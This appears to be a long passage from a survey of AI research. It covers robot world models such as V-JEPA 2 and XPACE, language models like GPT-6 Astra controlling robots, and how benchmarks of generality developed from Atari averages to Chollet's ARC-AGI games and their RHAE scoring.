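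| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasping a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasping a box | 0 | 25 |
| Moving a cup already in the gripper | 15 | 75 |
| Moving a box already in the gripper | 70 | 75 |
| Picking up a cup and placing it | 15 | 80 |
| Picking up a box and placing it | 10 | 65 |

Oddly, the robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one. This is probably because people supplied two extra pictures for the longer task, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. People had therefore already done much of the planning by breaking the task into parts.

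Predicting representations also saved time. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose a movement, so a pick-and-place task of 18 movements took about five minutes. Cosmos, a video generator that Assran and colleagues adapted for comparison, took four minutes per movement and never completed a pick-and-place task.

The results are good evidence that a model can learn to control an arm in a new place from a lot of video and very little robot data. They don't show how much the internet video contributed, because Octo differed from V-JEPA 2 in its design as well as its data. People also had to find a camera position that worked. Planning further ahead was hard because errors build up from one prediction to the next and the number of possible plans grows very quickly. With ten choices per movement, there are 100,000 plans of five movements.

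### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which says on its website that real intelligence "does not start in language. It starts in the world." The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would begin with fundamental research instead of a quick product. LeCun expects language models to become more useful, particularly for writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports.

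In May 2026 LeCun and two academic colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a type of JEPA recovers the true hidden variables behind its inputs, such as an object's position and speed. They also simulated a two-joint arm and measured how well the model recovered the joint angles, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model scored about 0.95 when its training data covered the possible positions evenly, but never above 0.5 when the data came from an agent trained to reach goals, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026).

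This is a useful warning for anyone who wants agents to learn from their own experience. An agent that pursues a reward repeats the movements that work, so it collects poor data on everything else. The theorem is narrower than this warning, because it applies only when the hidden variables follow a bell curve, and few things outside a laboratory do so exactly.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) supplied a method for training the stacked predictors that LeCun described in 2022. Each level learns its own representation, and its steps cover twice as much time as those of the level below. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to cross a maze. The top level planned a route to the goal, and the first position on that route became the target for the level below. This continued down to the bottom level, which chose the leg movements. Without being told what to keep, the upper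 levels kept track of the ant's position but lost most of the detail about its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead.

The method solved 73% of the mazes with three levels, 63% with four and 18% with one. Three levels also used less computation than one. Zhang and colleagues tested another version with several timescales but only one representation, and the full method succeeded nearly twice as often on the maze. The two versions did about equally well on another navigation task and a block-pushing task. With three levels, both did badly at pushing the block, probably because the recordings were too short to train the upper levels.

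All of these tests took place in simulations with a fixed camera and background. Zhang and colleagues also trained the method on video of real robots. It made better plans there, but they compared those plans with recordings and did not run them on a robot.

*RoboJEPA* (2026), also by AMI researchers, measured how the prediction errors of such models fall as the models grow and learn from more robot demonstrations. Larger models also planned better. The largest had 8 billion parameters, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). Similar steady gains persuaded laboratories to build ever larger language models. Those laboratories could collect text from the internet, but someone has to record each robot demonstration.

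### Robots that practise

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, used demonstrations to train a robot that completed 11 of 15 household challenges, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. For each task, a person steered the robot through the job hundreds of times, and the company trained a model on the recordings. The designer of the challenges had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but the robot did both using only cameras. This counts against the idea that a machine can learn such skills only through touch.

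Demonstrations mostly show a job going well. A robot that copies them will sooner or later make a small mistake, end up in a situation nobody demonstrated, and make a bigger one. Its own attempts include these situations. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that it had trained a model on its robots' own attempts as well as on demonstrations and on corrections from people who took over when something went wrong. This more than halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The gain came from practising particular jobs, and the model had already learned from a great deal of human data.

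Practice on a real robot is slow, so other groups use simulators. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, trained a model called MolmoBot entirely in simulation, and it can pick up objects and open drawers and doors on real robots without further training. Its developers attribute this to the variety of simulated rooms, objects and camera positions, according to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*. The CoinRun experiments had also suggested that varied training helps a model handle new situations.

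Programming agents have made it easier to create varied simulations. Einsia AI (2026) used them to turn real robot videos into 10,807 simulated tasks, each with a program that checks the result. Training on about 17,000 records of interaction with these tasks raised a language model's success rate on 500 tasks it had not practised from 0.8% to 21.2%. These figures come from the company's press release.

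### From human hands to a humanoid

People have recorded far more human activity than robot activity. *XPACE* (2026), by the World Model Team at XPENG Robotics, combines recordings of both in one model for IRON, the company's humanoid robot. The team sorted 5,000 hours of video into four kinds.

| Recording | What comes with the video | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday activity, filmed from the person's viewpoint | Nothing about movement | How scenes change |
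| People handling objects | Positions of hands and wrists | How people carry out tasks |
| "Bridge" clips that resemble the robot's tasks or workplace | Varies | How human activity relates to the robot's |
| People controlling IRON remotely | The robot's own commands | How to move this robot |

Training starts with predicting video, adds predicting movements, and then gives increasing weight to the bridge and robot recordings. The resulting robot could apply skills it had seen only people perform to tasks missing from its own demonstrations, so some physical knowledge passes from one body to another through recordings.

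Human video does not supply everything a robot needs. Everyday video contains no commands, and even a precise record of a human wrist's movements cannot directly control a robot's motors, so the model has to convert movements separately for each kind of body. Human video also differs from the robot's view in camera angle and surroundings, so the team needed the bridge clips. IRON still needed demonstrations on its own hardware.

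Videos of people also do not contain the robot's mistakes, so the team used the model's own video simulator to generate examples in which the robot drifts off course and recovers. They trained the model on the convincing ones, and IRON then completed more real tasks. To make the simulator believable, they also had to train it on failures, because a simulator trained only on successes tends to predict success even when the robot does the wrong thing.

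### Language models at the controls

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 unexpectedly tested LeCun's view of language models. People soon found that this general model could control robots directly by specifying exact gripper positions. In one demonstration, it used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

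NVIDIA's researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated manipulation tasks without training it on any robot data. It succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the same leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). OpenAI then merged its robotics team into its general research. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build robots on video models such as Sora, but they changed their minds when general models worked. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the merger is weaker evidence for general models than the test.

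Astra's best mode used about $36 of computing per success. A simpler mode cost about $2 per success and succeeded 66.3% of the time, but took almost 19 seconds to choose each action, while specialised models respond in milliseconds. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also runs a robotics company, points out that companies like his have experience from robots working in factories, which the AI laboratories may lack.

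Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) shows more exactly where language models struggle. In this benchmark, nine models wrote code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice sessions on each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

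All nine models walked the robot to its destination every time without moving any of the packages in the way. Most models usually played a whole melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got five dishes into the rack, and none of them put any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate test with a fragile dish, seven of the nine broke it at least once, despite a warning in the instructions.

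The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It never failed at walking, the piano, an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, which made up 40 of the attempts. On the other six tasks, which included chess and watering plants, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts.

This fits the argument for embodiment fairly well. Text describes routes, melodies and sums precisely, but conveys little about how to close three fingers around a wet plate. The software between the model and the robot also matters. In another experiment, Astra controlled real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. Without any change to the model, new control tools that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once raised its successes from five out of ten to ten out of ten and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4.

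### Levels of embodied intelligence

In 2025 Yequan Wang and Aixin Sun proposed a five-level scale for robots. A robot on the first level completes single tasks, and one on the second combines skills it already has. Robots on the higher levels handle a growing range of unfamiliar tasks and situations, and one on the fifth can do whatever people ask in everyday life.

The robots of 2026 are mostly on the lower two levels. Physical Intelligence's household robot learned its jobs one at a time, and IRON has begun to do tasks it has seen only people perform. Real homes are harder than either company's tests. Robots failed about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Ticong (2026) describes in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. That figure predates GPT-6 Astra, but the laundry results suggest a more capable language model alone would not have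 lowered it much.

Astra is hard to place on the scale. It understands far more kinds of request than a specialised robot does, which is a feature of the higher levels, but it can't reliably do some of the single tasks at the bottom. On another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo, Astra did very well on tasks that called for general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on tasks that required precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models showed the opposite pattern. Astra briefly had the highest average, but another model might have come first if the 42 tasks had included a couple more that required precision, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*.

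## How the tests of generality changed, 2013 to 2026

Any average score depends on the tasks it includes, just as RoboDojo's ranking of robot models does. Researchers met this problem early, when they began to judge learning agents by their average score over a set of Atari games.

### Averages over many games

After 2013, Atari researchers treated a method as general if it did well across the whole list of games, measured by the mean or median of its human-normalised scores (0% for random play, 100% for the human tester).

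A mean can hide total failure on some games. Take two more imaginary agents, Cedar and Elm, and three games.

| Game | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 1,500% | 110% |
| Maze | 0% | 95% |
| Boxing | 0% | 95% |
| **Mean** | **500%** | **100%** |
| **Median** | **0%** | **95%** |
| **Mean with each score capped at 100%** | **33%** | **97%** |

Cedar can't play two of the three games at all, but its mean score is five times Elm's. Scores can rise almost without limit but can hardly fall below 0%, so one enormous score makes up for many failures.

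The median reveals Cedar's weakness, but it can hide failures too. An agent that scores 150%, 120% and 0% has a median of 120%. Over 57 Atari games, the median is the 29th-best score, so MuZero's median of 2,041% would have been the same if it had scored nothing on its 28 worst games. Capping each score at 100% works better, because an agent can then raise its average only by improving at games where it is still worse than a person.

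Still, developers knew the games beforehand and could give an agent as much practice at each one as their resources allowed.

### Buying skill with data

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought this made the scores almost useless as a measure of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" any level of skill. It describes a hypothetical program that is little more than a huge table of situations, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one in the table. With enough data it could master any video game, but the table would not help it with the next game.

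His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top Dota 2 players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Skill at chess is a good sign of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing how to play and a person has to learn from a fairly small number of games. A machine may have become just as good in some other way. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. In simplified form, his measure is

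difficulty of generalising to the tasks / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over a chosen range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 10,000, the quicker one is more intelligent.

Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, and he put agents that play unseen CoinRun levels in this category. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the developers didn't foresee, such as making coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation reaches entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought only humans, and possibly some other animals, had shown it.

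Even human intelligence is general only over a certain range. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but much worse at finding the longest. Chollet compared this limited range to physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb but not survive on Venus.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that learning skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but reasonably doubts that it is all of intelligence. A more practical difficulty is calculating the denominator of Chollet's measure, which covers prior knowledge and experience. Nobody knows how to put a language model's 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and a child's inheritance from evolution on the same scale.

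### Puzzles made of coloured grids

Chollet got around this difficulty by designing a test that needs very little prior knowledge. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that Chollet considered close to innate, such as objects and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

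Language models made almost no progress on these puzzles between 2020, when GPT-3 scored 0%, and 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, had a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, ready by March 2025. People took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the original. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

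The foundation thought that better reasoning explained some of these gains, but also suspected that developers had trained some of the skill into their models, perhaps without meaning to. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own answers and train on them.

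### Games without instructions

The foundation responded in March 2026 by releasing a set of games, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. It isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, so it has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

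Every game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked whether one short program could solve two different games, which would mean the games were too alike. A million random moves should not complete any level after the tutorial.

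Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private for testing. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, because an agent tested on games similar to those it had practised on would show only local generalisation.

### Counting actions

The score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. It compares the number of actions the agent uses on each level with the number that people used when they first saw the game:

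level score = (human actions / agent actions)², with a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. The score is the square of the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that uses twice as many actions as the human figure scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. An unsolved level scores 0. Only moves in the game count as actions, and the agent's thinking time is unlimited.

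Later levels carry more weight. For a game with n levels and level scores S₁ to Sₙ,

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A game's score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the mean of all the game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels and the agent solves the first three.

| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Ratio | Level score | Weight × score |
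|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | Not solved | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not solved | – | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.95 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 33%. Its limit was 6/15, or 40%, because it solved levels with a combined weight of 6. With neither cap, level 3 would have scored 4 and the agent would have got 90% for a game it never finished, using the same trick as Cedar. This calculation follows ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The formula in the research paper applies the cap before squaring, which would give 36%.

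A score of 100% is a demanding standard for people too. Every game is solvable, but many players didn't solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one public game, six of ten players finished all seven levels and one finished none. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize originally compared agents with the second-best human player. It later switched to the median and raised the cap, which made high scores easier to get.

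### Low scores and discarded memories

At launch, the best models scored close to zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20%. The foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, reasoning that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need software written for the test. It had seen that such software could make a model look more general than it was. With software that researchers had built around three public games, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of another game, but stayed at 0% on a different one.

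In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed much of the poor score of the company's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the foundation's harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

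A person who couldn't remember their last thought would also do badly at these games. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it already used the change in its products, and the change gave the model no information about the games. The low scores at launch were therefore partly due to missing memory.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between steps and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several reasoning settings.

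| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered when the model could keep its reasoning, but more reasoning helped a great deal when it had only notes. Some coverage was suspicious of the headline figure because it rose from 98.6% in a draft announcement to 99.9% in the published version, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. The foundation's table lists both numbers, at different settings.

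Astra turned what it saw into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking a game and planning moves, in effect building a world model of each game from its own experience. Like the mathematical proofs of 2026, this is a case of a system going beyond the human text it started from, since the games contain no language and their rules were new. It also partly answers Sutton's complaint that language models don't respond to what happens, because within a game Astra changed its behaviour in response to the effects of its actions.

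It doesn't show that Astra can learn over a lifetime, because the foundation's harness carries notes from level to level but not from one game to the next, and the model's weights stay fixed. Silver and Sutton's broad definition would count this use of notes as learning, but the Alberta Plan requires much more.

It is also unclear whether the skill came from pretraining or from practice on tasks that resemble these games, because outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training. Results on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules that appeared in August 2026, suggest that the skill isn't limited to the ARC format. Astra solved 19 of the benchmark's 21 public games at the maximum setting with a basic harness, according to *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

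Zeng and colleagues also tested how much an agent gains from a better way of storing what it has learned. Their harness makes a model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program against every move so far, and use it to search for a plan. On the public ARC games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with this harness and 58.7% with a harness for writing code. On the ten hardest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness and 58.8% when it kept its theory in ordinary prose. The public games are easier, and the foundation warns against using them to measure progress, but the comparison between versions of the harness is still informative.

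RHAE leaves out most of what Chollet put in his 2019 definition. It counts the actions an agent takes in a new game, but not the agent's prior experience or the computing it uses. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each. ARC Prize estimated that the energy a person's brain uses on one game is worth less than a tenth of a cent. A company's price and the cost of a brain's energy aren't quite comparable, but the gap is very large.

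### Why the organisers don't call it AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to around Astra's release. The foundation praised Astra as a step change but declined to call it AGI. Unlike real work, the foundation's games have fixed rules, a single right goal and no chance events, and a person can finish one in about 20 minutes.

Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired, said at the start in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a solved benchmark wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that an unsolved one was good evidence that it hadn't. ARC Prize had taken the same view of the gap between people and machines in such games. The test was meant to show that AGI hadn't arrived, and it can't do that now that several models score above 97%.

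The July episode shows that even this one-way reading needs care, because a model could fail when the software around it deleted its reasoning. Other models' scores are a better argument for keeping the test. In October 2026 a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at working out a rule from examples doesn't guarantee skill at finding one by acting.

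Astra made a large gain on unfamiliar games. However, Live Science reported that its score on the Artificial Analysis index, an average over many kinds of task, was the same as its predecessor's.

### Levels and degrees

In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed classifying systems by how well they perform and how widely. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare a system with skilled adults:

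| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | Better than 50% of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90% |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99% |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version, and level 0 covers software without AI. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso, and the chatbots of 2023 were Emerging AGI.

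In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees and that dividing systems into narrow and general is too coarse. Their scale runs from G.0, which means no ability in any domain, to G.5.

| Degree | Range of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A family of similar tasks, such as board games | – |
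| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| G.4 | Most domains of human thinking | – |
| G.5 | All of them | – |

This scale divides breadth more finely but defines quality more vaguely, requiring a system to operate "successfully" without giving a percentile. Astra is at least G.3, and could be G.4 if success means giving a useful answer. G.4 is still some way off if success means meeting the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, which no model met on any task in Epoch's November test.

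Neither scale directly measures how quickly a system learns, so a program that had practised every task for centuries could get the same ratings as one that learned each task in an afternoon. The word "most" also has the same problem as medians, since a system can be Competent at most tasks and very poor at the rest.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), addresses the second problem by scoring faculties separately rather than averaging them. It lists ten, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Each would be tested with private tasks, which a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school would also take. The resulting profile would show where the system falls among those adults on each faculty, so a serious weakness in one would stay visible. Burnell and colleagues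 say that good tests of learning are among those still missing.

They also favour testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because users never interact with the model alone. That would support using Astra's adapter score. They accept the drawback that a model would seem more intelligent whenever someone improved the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

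The same system can pass one definition of AGI and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current models are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It found that, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels, learning efficiency and human psychological tests did not, and the evidence was too limited to decide whether an economic definition did. Aguilera Briones reports that *A Definition of AGI*, the source of the psychological definition, found models particularly weak at storing new long-term memories, which lifelong learners are supposed to be good at.

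### Reward over a lifetime

The Alberta Plan has no place for a separate test, because its agents never stop learning. The natural measure for such an agent is the reward it collects over its whole life of T steps:

average lifetime reward = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Mistakes an agent makes while learning count in full. Suppose one agent, Fir, is trained beforehand and never changes, while another, Hazel, learns as it goes. Each runs for a million steps, and the environment changes halfway through.

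| Steps | Fir's reward per step | Hazel's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | 8 | 4 |
| Next 400,000 | 8 | 7 |
| 100,000 after the change | 3 | 3 |
| Last 400,000 | 3 | 7 |
| **Lifetime average** | **5.5** | **6.3** |

A test just before the change would have scored Fir 8 and Hazel 7. Over a lifetime, Hazel scores higher because it recovers. Without the change, Fir would have averaged 8 and Hazel 6.7, so which agent scores higher depends on how often the world changes and how long the agents live.

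ARC-AGI-3 works a little like this, since an agent's clumsy early moves in a game count against it. But each game is very short, and the agent starts the next one from scratch.

Lifetime reward does not measure breadth by itself, because an agent could collect a great deal of it by doing one simple job forever. Rewards from different environments also have different units, so averaging them requires something like the human-normalised score, with its faults. A strict comparison should also count Fir's training before release as part of its life, and someone would then have to decide how much reward it earned while training on internet text.

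### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did by 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in October 2026. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and this test measures discovery, which is at the far end of that range.

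The year 1911 is a clever choice. By then physicists had special relativity, Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and the mathematics of curved spaces. They also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity explains that figure, so judges could check an answer against it instead of relying on taste.

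Keeping out later knowledge would be hard, because one modern textbook in the training data or a hint from a physicist writing the prompts could give the answer away. Writing from before 1911 is also a small fraction of what today's models are trained on, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little text to learn to reason well. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. A pass would be impressive evidence of the ability to discover, but we would learn very little from a failure. ARC Prize intended the reverse for its games.

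A pass would be some evidence against the view that discovery requires an agent to interact with the world. But Einstein relied largely on thought experiments and observations that others had already made. Discoveries that depended on new experiments, such as much of quantum physics, would be a harder test for a system that learns only from text.

### Which results would count against each programme

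Few of the researchers who disagree about experience have said what result would change their minds. Their claims do imply some tests, however.

| Programme | What it expects | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated worlds (Clune, XLand) | More varied practice widens an agent's abilities | Scores on held-out worlds stop rising as variety grows, or never carry over to real tasks |
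| Lifelong learning (Sutton, Javed) | In a big world, an agent has to keep learning | A model with fixed weights and good notes earns as much lifetime reward through years of change |
| Learning without human data (Silver) | A self-taught learner will overtake one that starts from text | With equal computing, the pretrained system stays ahead on held-out tasks outside games |
| Pretraining, then trial and error | Practice on checkable tasks helps with other work | Held-out work that no program can mark stops improving while checkable scores keep rising |
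| World models from video (LeCun) | Language is the wrong foundation | A general language model does delicate physical work as reliably as models trained on video |

If their system failed a test, supporters of "Reward is enough" could say that the agent needed more practice, and supporters of language models could blame the harness, as OpenAI did in July with good reason. Researchers could make both excuses harder to defend by fixing the amount of computing, the harness and the held-out tasks before the test. Lifetime comparisons would also require waiting for the lifetime to pass.

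Chollet has come closest to publicly conceding a point. In 2019 he said the neural networks of the time were capable only of local generalisation, but left open the possibility that later ones would do more. When o3 solved three quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, he wrote that it adapted to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had, and that people's intuitions about AI would have to change.
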